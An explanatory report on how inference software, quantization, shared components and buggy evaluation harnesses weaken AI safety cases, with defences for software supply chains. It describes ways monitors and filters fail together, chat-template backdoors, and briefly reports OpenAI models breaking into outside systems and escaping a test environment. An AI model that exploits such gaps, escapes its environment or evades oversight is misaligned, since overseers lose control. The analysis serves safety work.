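The first began on 5 August, when some requests for the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer conversations. It initially affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. After a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic between servers, this rose to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had a much worse experience than others.

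The second fault came from a wrong setting on servers that used TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the fault affected two Opus models for a few days and Sonnet 4 for just over a week.

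The third was in a compiler, XLA, which translates a model's code into instructions for TPUs. Claude calculated token probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but XLA converted some operations to 32 bits to make them faster. Different parts of the sampling code could then rank different tokens as most likely, and the code sometimes excluded the most likely token.

In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround for dropped tokens. Its engineers removed the workaround in late August 2025 while rewriting the sampling code, because they thought they had fixed the cause. It had been hiding a deeper fault in the approximate method the code used to find the most likely tokens quickly. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, this method sometimes returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could also change the result.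 Anthropic eventually switched to an exact method and accepted a small loss of speed.

Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations did not show the decline that users were reporting. One reason was that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a bad token may not change the final score. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. Because each fault had different symptoms on different hardware, users sent what Anthropic called a "confusing mix of reports". On 12 September, 38 days after the first fault appeared, Anthropic's status page *Model output quality* (2025) announced that engineers had identified the causes.

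InfoQ quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who criticised an apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces of code automatically. The criticism seems fair, because a test comparing the approximate method with an exact one might have caught the compiler fault before users did. But the test would have needed the right batch size and surrounding operations, so a simple one could easily have missed the fault.

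Other companies may have had similar faults without disclosing them. In *Anthropic*, a blog post about the incident, Willison quotes the company as saying it doesn't typically share this level of technical detail.

### How quantization changes refusals

A quantized copy has rounded weights, so it is not strictly the same model as the original, but many users treat it as the same.

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 51 versions of six models with up to about 7 billion weights. Some used the formats of llama.cpp, and others used AWQ or GPTQ, two methods that store weights in 4 bits. In nine versions, the quality of ordinary answers stayed within two percentage points of the original or improved, while refusals of harmful requests fell by at least ten points. Five of the nine were:

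| Model | Format | Change in answer quality (points) | Change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Q2_K (about 2 bits) | +2.4 | −12.3 |

The changes in refusals are all multiples of 1/220, so each was probably measured on 220 answers, which is enough to establish the large drops. An operator who tested only the quality of ordinary answers would have approved all five versions.

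The format made a big difference. In the llama.cpp formats with about 4 bits or more, refusals changed by no more than 2.7 points, as judged by a language model. One of these formats, Q4_K_M, is 4-bit, so the number of bits alone doesn't explain the losses with AWQ and GPTQ.

Other researchers found much smaller effects from the same two methods, AWQ and GPTQ. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), Gemma 7B gave safe answers to 92.9% of harmful English prompts at full precision, 93.7% with AWQ and 93.4% with GPTQ. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 83.3%, 80.6% and 78.7%, and repeated runs varied by about three points. The percentages are consistent with three runs of 315 prompts each.

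Model size probably explains part of the disagreement, since Kadadekar's worst results came from two of the smallest models. Size can't explain all of it, because Mistral 7B also stopped refusing some prompts. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) found that Mistral 7B, quantized with a different 4-bit method, stopped refusing 9% of the harmful prompts it had previously refused. AWQ and GPTQ also use sample text to determine how to round the weights, so two developers who use different text can make different quantized copies of the same model.

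Averages can hide these effects. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) measured small models' refusal rates on 250 harmless prompts. The average was 18.6% at 16 bits and 19.1% at 4 bits, but the rate rose by 22.4 points in one Qwen2.5 model and fell by 15.2 points in another.

It is still unclear whether quantization damages a model's refusals more than random changes of the same size to its weights would. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* points out that earlier studies had not made this comparison.

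### Settings that leave the weights alone

An engine can also save memory without changing the weights by quantizing the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so that the engine doesn't have to recalculate them. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) tested this with 320 harmful prompts. DeepSeek 7B refused 51.9% of them with a 16-bit cache, 49.7% at 4 bits and 16.6% at 2 bits. Gemma 2 9B's refusal rate held at about 72% down to 3 bits, then fell to 13.4% at 2 bits.

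A small change in the refusal rate can hide many more changes in individual answers. At 4 bits, Mistral 7B's refusal rate fell only from 35.6% to 33.4%, or from 114 prompts to 107. But the model answered 23 prompts it had previously refused, and refused 16 it had previously answered.

Mixture-of-experts models contain many parts called experts and use a few of them for each token. An operator can save computing time by setting the model to use fewer than the developer intended. *SafeStart* (2026) tested a model that normally uses eight. Its rate of harmful answers was 1.27% with eight or six experts, 2.54% with four and 31.57% with two. The counts imply 472 prompts. With two experts, the automated judge behind these rates may have mistaken a lot of broken text for harmful advice. The researchers classed 67 of the 147 newly harmful answers as degenerate, and a second automated judge found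 a rise of only 1.48 points.

The evidence on chat templates is thinner. *BioRefusalAudit* (2026) found that refusals by Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, depended heavily on template formatting. With the standard template, the model refused 65 of 75 biology prompts, some of them harmless. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) reports that a safety-oriented template combined with a similar system prompt raised refusals of malicious requests by 12.5% on average. Because the two were combined, this figure doesn't show how much the template contributed. The same paper shows that an attacker can also use a template to plant hidden instructions.

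Direct comparisons of engines are scarce and hard to do well. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026) compares five ways of running a model, including vLLM and Ollama, with the same precision and hardware. Two of the five share one loaded copy of the model, so any difference between them must come from elsewhere, such as prompt handling or default settings. But Ollama downloads its own converted copy, so differences between its answers and vLLM's could come from either the engine or the file. The researchers count the conversion as part of the effect of choosing Ollama, since its users can't avoid it. That is reasonable when choosing between engines, but it doesn't help locate a fault.

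Random sampling complicates all these comparisons. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested four models on the same harmful prompts with different temperatures and random seeds (the numbers that start the random choices). Depending on the model, 6.7% to 12.0% of the prompts got highly inconsistent responses. If a study runs each prompt only once, this variation can look like an effect of the engine.

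*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5 7B kept only about 90% to 93% of its temperature-0 refusals when sampling at a high temperature. A fault like Agno's could therefore reduce refusals as well as make answers less predictable, although these experiments used open models, not Claude.

Most of this research used automated judges and models with fewer than 10 billion weights. It shows that software settings can change refusals substantially, but it doesn't establish how large the effect is in the largest commercial models.

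### Why operators may blame the model

A fault in a popular engine could reach many deployments while being very hard to notice in any one of them. Suppose 1,000 companies use the same engine, each receives 100 harmful requests a day, and a new release lowers their models' refusal rate for these requests from 98% to 96%. Each company then gives four harmful answers a day instead of two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across all the companies, that adds up to 2,000 more harmful answers a day. A wrong template in a popular model's repository could spread in a similar way, because users download it with the model and developers of derivatives often copy it.

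The companies might not recognise a common cause even if they compared their findings. Quantization made one Qwen2.5 model refuse more harmless prompts and another refuse fewer, so a single engine fault could also have opposite effects on different models. The fault might appear only on certain hardware or when servers are busy, so an engineer who tested one prompt on a quiet server would find nothing wrong.

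Users can mistake a change in the surrounding software for a change in the model, because they see the model's name and know that it makes mistakes. In March and April 2026, users again complained that Claude had become worse at programming. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes this to three changes to Claude Code and related products, not to the models or the software that ran them. The first reduced the default amount of reasoning. The second was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but a bug deleted it at every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful. The third was an instruction to keep answers short, which reduced performance by 3% in a later evaluation.

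The bug that deleted Claude's reasoning had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. Two unrelated experiments then made it hard to reproduce, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause, even though it controls the model, the servers and the programming tool. A company that runs another developer's weights on an open-source engine knows much less about all three, and may not have noticed that its last rebuild installed a new version of the engine.

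If such a company wrongly blames the model, it may replace the model and keep the faulty engine. Or it may fine-tune the model until the answers look right again, and a later repair to the engine could then make the answers worse.

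## Why shared components weaken a safety case

Fine-tuning a model to make up for a faulty engine also makes its safety tests out of date, because those tests covered the old weights. Developers rely on such tests when they write a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The nuclear power and aviation industries have long used safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) reports significant interest since 2024 in writing them for the most advanced AI models.

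### A safety case for one chatbot

Suppose a company runs a chatbot on an open-weight model and wants to argue that the chatbot is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon. In tests, the model refused nearly every harmful request. An input filter, usually a smaller model, checks each question before it reaches the chatbot, and an output filter checks each answer. A monitor searches the logs for people who keep making harmful requests, so staff can close their accounts. The company also assumes that the system it tested is the one its customers use.

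Each part of this argument depends on components that other companies use too, and some components support several parts at once:

| Part of the argument | Shared packages | Shared weights | Shared evaluation tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model refuses harmful requests | Inference engine, tokenizer library | Base model | Benchmark and scoring software |
| The filters block what the model would answer | The same engine, and the gateway that calls the filters | Possibly the same base model | Often the same harmful prompts |
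| The monitor finds repeated attempts | The gateway that writes the logs | Possibly the same base model | Model that grades the monitor's decisions |
| The tested system is the deployed one | Any package that can update itself | Any model loaded without a fixed commit | Software that may run the model with its own settings |

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through a fuller version for an imaginary developer. The top claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, doesn't pose a risk above a set threshold. To support this claim, the developer hires people to try to get harmful requests past the safeguards and records how long this takes. The developer then uses a separate model to estimate how many would-be criminals would give up.

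Two of the supporting claims are that the tested safeguards are a conservative stand-in for the deployed ones, and that the deployed safeguards will stay in place and keep working. A faulty gateway release could make both claims false without changing any test results. Another claim is that the model behaves in deployment as it did in the test. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a model that fakes good behaviour during evaluations, but a new inference engine can also make this claim false, even if the model isn't deceptive.

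### When two safeguards fail together

Developers use several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. Suppose two filters each miss one harmful request in 100. If their failures are independent, meaning that a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely, both will miss one in 10,000 harmful requests (1/100 × 1/100).

The filters are not independent if they share a component or a flaw that can make them fail at the same time. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and the simplest way to estimate its effect is the beta-factor model. If each safeguard fails with probability Q, the model assigns a share β of those failures to common causes and treats the rest as independent. The probability that both safeguards fail is then approximately

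βQ + [(1 − β)Q]²

With Q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, this is 0.001 + 0.009² = 0.001081, so about 10.8 of every 10,000 harmful requests get past both filters. That is nearly 11 times the rate for independent filters, although only a tenth of each filter's failures have a shared cause.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Requests that both filters miss, per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 |
| 1% | 2.0 |
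| 10% | 10.8 |
| 50% | 50.3 |
| 100% | 100 |

If two filters each miss 1% of requests and 10% of those misses come from a shared flaw (β = 10%), both filters miss about 10.8 requests in every 10,000. Halving each filter's independent failures only reduces this to 10.2. Adding a third filter with the same flaw reduces it to 10.0, whereas three independent filters would all miss just one request in a million. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on experience at the Large Hadron Collider, makes the same general point that when independent failures are rare, even a small common cause can account for most joint failures.

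*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives a more extreme example. Ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten would all fail together one time in ten billion if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if their failures coincided perfectly. With a β of 10%, all ten would fail together about one time in 100, as often as a single technique with that failure rate.

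The formula also shows how much less reliable each filter can be if the two are independent. Two fully independent filters that each miss 3.3 requests in 100 do as well together as two filters that each miss one in 100 with a β of 10%. Sharing an engine can still be the better choice, because a popular, well-tested engine may have far fewer faults than one that a company writes for itself. But in this example, the shared engine has to be more than three times as reliable to make up for the common failures.

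An average failure rate also doesn't show when the failures happen. If a faulty gateway release turned off both filters for nine hours in a year, they would be off together about 0.1% of the time, the same as the common-cause part of the example. Every harmful request in those nine hours would get through, and an attacker who noticed could send thousands.

### How little anyone knows about beta

The 10% is only an illustration, and β is hard to estimate even in established engineering. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) notes that analysts generally have plenty of information about how often a component fails but very little about how often components fail together.

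*Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), a paper on digital control systems in nuclear power plants, distinguishes the cause of a failure from the coupling mechanism that lets it affect several components. In a chatbot, the cause might be an error in a tokenizer file, and the coupling mechanism might be that the model and both filters load that file. Some methods estimate β by scoring a design on several qualities and adding or multiplying the scores. One of these methods sets the highest and lowest possible results to match values in earlier literature, so the estimate depends largely on an engineer's judgement and past experience.

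AI developers have much less experience to draw on, and their software changes every few weeks. They can measure one part of β by sending the same attacks to several safeguards and counting how often all of them fail. Clymer and colleagues' main test does something close to this, because attackers face refusal training and both filters together. The developer therefore doesn't have to multiply separate failure rates and assume they are independent.

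A test like that measures the filters' shared blind spots but not the risk that a later package release disables two of them. A β measured on ordinary harmful requests could also be much too low for an attacker who has found a prompt that gets past one filter and tries it on the next.

Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions under which they might fail, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of them. Their analysis is theoretical and covers ways of making the model itself safe, such as training it on human feedback, rather than filters and monitors. It gives a reason to doubt that β is near zero, but does not estimate its value.

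### Algorithmic monoculture

Research on hiring and other decisions has studied a related problem called algorithmic monoculture, where many decision-makers use the same algorithm. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises the founding paper, by Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021). An employer may do best by choosing the most accurate screening tool. But if its competitors choose the same tool, they all make the same mistakes, and the overall result can be worse than if each had relied on its own less accurate judgement.

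Bommasani and colleagues (2022) propose a component-sharing hypothesis, which holds that systems built from the same data or models tend to produce the same outcomes for the same person. If employers screen applicants with such systems, an applicant wrongly rejected by one may be rejected by all of them. With safety filters, the danger is wrongful acceptance, since a harmful prompt that gets past one company's filter may get past every filter built from the same model.

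*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. One dataset, from Helm, a Stanford project that publishes test results, covered 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Each question had three wrong answers, so two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. When both models were wrong, they agreed 60% of the time. In a second dataset, with 349 models from a Hugging Face leaderboard, they agreed 42% of the time, against about 13% by chance.

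Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company, or with the same basic design, made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models, but an undisclosed link seems more likely than coincidence.

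Mistakes in the answer key may explain some of the agreement, because two good models can both give the correct answer and be marked wrong. This would also make better models look more alike.

The 60% figure is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both have failed. It doesn't estimate β, which depends on how often they fail together. Two filters that can only answer "harmful" or "harmless" always give the same wrong answer when both fail on the same input, however rarely that happens.

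Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each employer interviews the top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers choosing at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. But some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, and good employers would reject them independently.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) generalizes this objection, arguing that the amount of monoculture a researcher finds depends on how much agreement they expected. One reason is that some questions are harder than others. Suppose two filters each catch 80% of harmful prompts. If their failures were independent, both would miss 4% of the prompts. But if half the prompts are easy and always caught, each filter needs to catch only 60% of the hard ones to reach 80% overall. Even if their failures on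 the hard prompts are independent, both filters miss 16% of those, or 8% of all prompts. That is twice the expected rate of joint failure, although the filters share no code, weights or training data.

The 8% figure matters to a safety case whatever its cause. But the company needs to know the cause to reduce the figure, because giving one filter a different base model won't help with prompts that are hard for every model.

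The choice of measure can also exaggerate how similar models are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. Each error is the model's forecast minus the actual outcome, which is the same for all three models. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any data or software, so these correlations are weak evidence of a common flaw.

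### Monitors that share a model with what they monitor

A company may build its monitor from the same base model as its chatbot because its engineers already know how to run that model. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models acting as monitors judged the same action more leniently when the set-up implied that they had taken it themselves. The effect was largest for incorrect code and harmful actions on a computer, where a monitor is most useful.

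The lenient judgements came from the implied authorship, since the action itself didn't change. A monitor with the same weights might therefore avoid much of this bias if it received the action as a log from another system. It could still favour its own writing without being told who wrote it, because earlier work cited in *Self-Attribution Bias* found that models give higher scores to text they find predictable, which includes their own. A backdoor inherited from the shared base model would also remain.

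Kim and colleagues found a similar problem when they used models to grade other models' answers. A judge model accepted a wrong answer whenever it had made the same mistake. Judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company as the judge.

Using another company's model as the monitor may help less than expected. In Kim and colleagues' analysis, two models' errors on Helm agreed only about two percentage points more often when the models came from the same company. On the Hugging Face data, sharing a company added about seven points and sharing a basic design added about eight. Most of the agreement remained even when the models shared neither. But these were exam questions, which can't reveal an inherited backdoor, and using a different base model protects much better against a backdoor than against shared errors.

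### Shared evaluation tools

The evidence in a safety case comes from an evaluation harness, the software that gives test questions to a model and scores its answers. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classified 16,560 issues that users and developers reported for 57 harnesses. Only 8.3% were scoring errors, but these are easy to miss because the harness still produces a believable number. Just 8.8% of the harnesses could alert users when scores got worse between runs.

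Several of the errors were in LM Eval, a widely used open-source harness. Its code for BBQ, a test of social bias, relied on certain answers always being in the same positions. When someone ran it on a dataset with a different layout, it misclassified more than 8,000 answers. Another bug gave Llama 3.1 8B almost perfect marks for summarising long documents. A user discovered it by comparing the marks with published results. On the TriviaQA quiz, Llama 2 7B scored 0.615 when LM Eval ran it with vLLM and 0.070 with Hugging Face's software, because the two handled tokens and text generation differently.

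Researchers can make scoring mistakes in their own safety tests too. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports a gap of 48 percentage points that shrank to 15 after a correction to the code that read the models' answers. The faulty code could treat letters outside the valid options as answers. In a joint exercise with Anthropic, OpenAI (2025) allowed for mistakes by the automatic grader and found that the Claude models it tested performed as well as its own o3 in one jailbreaking scenario.

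None of these cases shows one scoring bug changing several companies' safety reports. The nearest documented case comes from METR, an organisation that measures how well AI models work on their own. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. It measures a task's length by how long a human expert takes to do it, and estimates the time horizon by fitting a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths.

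Until March 2026, METR's time-horizon calculation included a term that made its fitted curves slightly too shallow. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that removing the term reduced recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. METR had used the same calculation for models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers, according to the update log in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. One mistake therefore biased the results for competing companies' best models in the same direction.

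The mistake was in the statistical analysis, not in the scoring of individual tasks, and the uncertainty in METR's estimates was usually much larger than 20%. The mistake also made the strongest models look more capable than they were, which is the safer direction for an error when a company argues that its model can't do something dangerous. An error that made models look less capable would have supported that argument for several companies at once.

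METR has moved from its own harness, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source one from the UK AI Security Institute. It tested five models on both, and two of them, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher with Vivaria, although the differences in time horizon were small (METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026)). METR also corrected or removed some tasks during an update because their scoring code had errors.

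Because many researchers use Inspect, more people can find its bugs, but any bug they miss can affect more reports. Manifund's *Inspect Evals*, a page about a collection of tests for Inspect, lists METR, the UK institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, among the collection's users. Inspect Evals' guide *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* warns that upgrading the collection can change results, partly because of bug fixes. Two safety reports that name the same test may therefore be based on different versions of its code.

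Test questions can be a shared source of error. OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, partly to judge whether its models could act on their own, which is one of the risks in its safety framework (OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024)). It later found serious flaws in the test and encouraged others to switch to SWE-Bench Pro (OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*).

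OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. Some tests rejected correct programs, which makes a model look less capable than it is, while others accepted incomplete ones. The tasks in both benchmarks came from the history of software projects, whose problem descriptions and tests were never meant for evaluating models. Switching benchmarks therefore left a major source of error in place.

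A shared scoring rule can also reward a useless model. The R-Judge benchmark tests whether models can tell if records of an AI agent's behaviour are safe, and 52.7% of the records are unsafe. It reports F1, a score that combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its warnings that are right. A program that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record and is right 52.7% of the time, which gives an F1 of 2 × 0.527/1.527, or 0.69. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found that this score was higher than those of five of the 21 models it compared. Anyone who chose a monitor by its R-Judge score could have picked one that raises far too many false alarms.

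### Testing one system and deploying another

Even a correct test result applies only to the system tested. For an AI agent, that system includes the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) describes a test that OpenAI developed after its models broke into outside systems in July 2026. In that test, switching from the research set-up to the production software and instructions could reduce the models' measured tendency to attack systems outside their task by more than 99%.

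That result is preliminary and specific to one test. It is reassuring for customers who use OpenAI's own product, but a company that builds different software around the same model can't rely on the lower figure.

Anthropic discovered that its February 2026 risk report had not considered platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters had been inactive on those platforms. Even if the filters had passed every test, they would have done nothing there. Staff who reviewed conversations found no clearly concerning misuse, but Anthropic changed its assessment of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low" and said that other unknown problems of this kind were now more likely.

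### What safety frameworks leave to security teams

Published safety documents seldom trace their claims down to software components. For the most detailed outside review, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six people spent about four months of working time on Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. They could not tell whether "the AI model" meant only the language model or also its tools, memory and filters. Even after reading the model card, Google's public summary of Gemini 2.5 Pro, they were unsure whether the safety case had played any part in the decision to deploy the model.

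In July 2024, a faulty update to a shared component, the security company CrowdStrike's software, crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The update did great damage without any stealth because so many computers accepted it automatically. The reviewers gave this as a counterexample to DeepMind's argument that an AI would need to be as good at acting unnoticed as the best humans to cause severe harm.

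OpenAI's framework requires a report on its safeguards before some deployments. According to the extracts in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the report should match each route to severe harm with safeguards, then cover how well they work, the remaining risk and any notable limitations. The report's writer could mention a shared dependency under limitations, but the listed items don't specifically require it.

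Two templates for safety cases partly address the risks of shared components. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes a pattern for models that change after deployment and connects claims to live measurements. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which covers robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against combining evidence without considering common-cause failure. The top claim in its template should also identify the system and model versions. Neither approach seems to be standard for chatbots.

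A developer could reply that its security team already handles dependencies. That division of work is sensible up to a point, because security staff know how to track vulnerable packages, and publishing a full list of a company's software could help attackers. Someone may be monitoring PyTorch even if the safety report doesn't mention it.

Security teams mostly look for attackers and known vulnerabilities. The three faults that made Claude's answers worse in 2025 involved neither. A security fix can also change the system that the safety team tested. A company that upgrades PyTorch within a day to fix a serious vulnerability has done its security work well, but the refusal rates in its safety case still come from the old version. Leaving the vulnerability open while the company repeats every test could be worse.

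Test environments can get less protection than products. After incidents in its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic concluded that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*). An attacker or agent that can alter a test environment may also be able to alter the results used in a safety case.

An organization can easily leave no one responsible for checking that its safeguards are independent. The security team may record the gateway as one fully patched package, while the safety team counts the input filter, output filter and monitor as three layers of protection. Both records can be accurate even if one faulty gateway release would bypass all three layers.

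Dividing responsibility for safety works least well when a small company runs someone else's open-weight model. The model's developer tested the original weights, often with its own software. The company's administrator, if it has one, keeps the server patched. Neither has checked whether the filters still work with the quantized copy and the engine version that customers are using.

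## Defences and what each one stops

A small company that runs someone else's open-weight model can close part of this gap cheaply, because most of the usual defences are free software or settings changes, but none of them covers all three kinds of failure.

| Defence | A part becomes unavailable | Tampering | Silent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinning by hash | No help | Blocks new or altered files | Blocks new errors, keeps old ones |
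| Waiting before upgrading | No help | Helps if someone finds it in time | Helps a little, and can backfire |
| Private mirror | Supplies files it already holds | Helps if a person approves new files | No help |
| Isolation, few privileges | No help | Limits the damage | No help |
| Provenance attestation | No help | Exposes files from outside the usual build process | No help |
| Model signing | Lets users trust copies from elsewhere | Exposes weights altered after signing | No help |
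| Bill of materials | Shows which systems need the part | Shows which systems are affected | Shows which systems are affected |
| Re-testing after a change | No help | May reveal changed answers | The best chance of finding it |

### Pinning by hash and private mirrors

A lock file that includes hashes is the strictest form of pinning. PyPI recommends creating one with a tool such as `uv lock`, and warns that the output of `pip freeze` doesn't count because it records versions without hashes. Anyone who installed LiteLLM from a lock file made before 24 March 2026 was safe from that day's malicious releases. PyPI also advises developers to pin the tools in their build pipelines by commit instead of version tag, which would have kept out the altered Trivy scanner.

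Pinning covers only the files listed in the lock file. On 27 January 2026 someone added a badly formatted entry to the list of model prices in LiteLLM's public repository. According to LiteLLM, the software silently fell back on an older list for about 20 minutes, and users of older versions lost cost tracking for newer models. The harm was trivial, but it affected people who had not upgraded anything.

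A lock file also holds back security fixes until the developer generates a new one, as Zimmermann and colleagues point out.

Developers who ask an AI model which versions to use may pin a vulnerable one. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten language models 1,000 programming tasks from Stack Overflow. Of the tasks where a model named versions, 36.7% to 55.7%, depending on the model, included one with a known vulnerability. Most of these vulnerabilities were public before the model's knowledge cutoff. Asking the models for safe versions made no meaningful difference, but supplying version limits from an outside source helped substantially.

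The study used tasks that gave each library a similar chance of appearing, so the percentages don't describe everyday code. All ten models favoured the same few risky releases, which is more worrying because their advice could leave many unrelated projects open to the same flaw.

A private mirror is the main defence against files becoming unavailable. A company with its own copies could have kept building software through the left-pad removal and the Hugging Face outage of April 2024. A mirror helps against tampering only if somebody approves new files before they enter it. The mirror also needs protection. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment through a flaw in the software that served as a mirror.

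### Waiting a few days or patching at once

Installers can also ignore very new releases. PyPI calls this a dependency cooldown and gives three days as an example. A three-day wait would have avoided all the malicious LiteLLM and telnyx releases, because PyPI blocked each within four hours. It would not have stopped the xz backdoor, which went unnoticed for nearly five weeks.

Waiting to install a new release helps only if someone else examines it first. The developer who traced the March malware had just installed it. If everyone waited, fewer people would discover malware by accident, but security companies would still scan new releases. PyPI automatically quarantined telnyx after trusted researchers doing this kind of work reported it. Most malware would probably still be found, though perhaps more slowly.

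A fixed delay can backfire with ordinary bugs because it also holds back the fix. LiteLLM marked version 1.100.0 as stable on 5 September 2026 with a fault that could exhaust a server's memory under certain conditions, then fixed it in version 1.100.1 on 9 September. An installer with a seven-day wait would have accepted the faulty version on 12 September and rejected the fixed one until 16 September. PyPI removes malware, but releases with ordinary bugs usually stay available.

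Waiting also delays security fixes, and AI has made the delay more dangerous. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes how researchers at Wiz used Claude Code to look for flaws in LiteLLM. Attackers can do the same, and a published fix makes their search easier, because comparing the old and new code shows where the flaw was. LiteLLM (2026) now assumes that attacks begin when it releases a fix, whereas they used to begin after the public warning.

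On 15 October, *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* (Woollacott, 2026) reported advice to patch immediately. Six days later, LiteLLM's newest release was malware. A company that installed every release immediately was protected from the published flaws but could have installed the malware, while one that waited two weeks avoided the malware but stayed exposed to the flaws.

LiteLLM tried to get around this when fixing another flaw, which let anyone who could reach an enterprise customer's gateway become its administrator. It released repaired versions to those customers through a private registry on 6 October, and to everyone on 27 October. The embargo ran a week longer than planned because the company struggled to make sure every customer knew about the fix and had installed it. Engineers had to build, test and publish each release twice, in the same weeks that LiteLLM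 relaxed its approval rule to get fixes out faster.

LiteLLM considers the trial a success and plans a permanent private registry. But this flaw affected only paying customers. If a flaw affected everyone, the company would have to either leave free users exposed for longer or give the fix to so many people that attackers could get it too. The company says it is considering how to include free users.

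A common compromise is to delay ordinary upgrades but install security fixes quickly. Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that propose upgrades, skip the waiting period for security updates by default. Somebody still has to decide what counts as a security update, and an attacker who has taken over a project could try to pass off a malicious release as one. Installing fixes quickly is usually right for a gateway that faces the internet, while fixes for a library that only runs inside a closed network can wait.

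### Isolation with few privileges

Isolation limits what malicious code can reach once it is running. An inference engine needs its weights and a connection to the gateway, but it rarely needs the internet, so an operator can block its other connections. Malware on that machine would find few keys and have no way to send them out.

A gateway is harder to isolate because it has to hold keys and contact outside services. An operator can still restrict it to approved addresses and give it keys with low spending limits. LiteLLM's *Docker Image Security Guide* says that the current container runs as an ordinary user, while some older ones can run as root, the account with full control.

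Build systems need the same treatment. In October the attacker added code to branches of LiteLLM's internal repositories, and the build system ran it with access to stored keys. Wang reports that the attacker got the two engineers' tokens this way. Restricting the stored keys to the release process would have made them harder to collect, although someone with an owner's token could probably have removed the restriction.

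Isolation does nothing about silent errors.

### What a valid signature proves

Provenance attestations record how a file was built. They could have exposed the malicious LiteLLM releases of March 2026, because those releases bypassed the project's build process. Users would have benefited only if earlier releases had carried attestations and the users' installers had rejected any release without one.

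That spring, LiteLLM expected signatures to protect users even if someone stole its publishing credentials. Dholakia added in *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* that testing and releasing now happened in separate repositories, which would make the release credentials harder to reach. But in October, an attacker used an owner's token to make the release process build a malicious copy of the code. The signature on the container for version 1.107.0 correctly showed that LiteLLM's pipeline had built it, so checking the signature would not have protected users from the malware inside.

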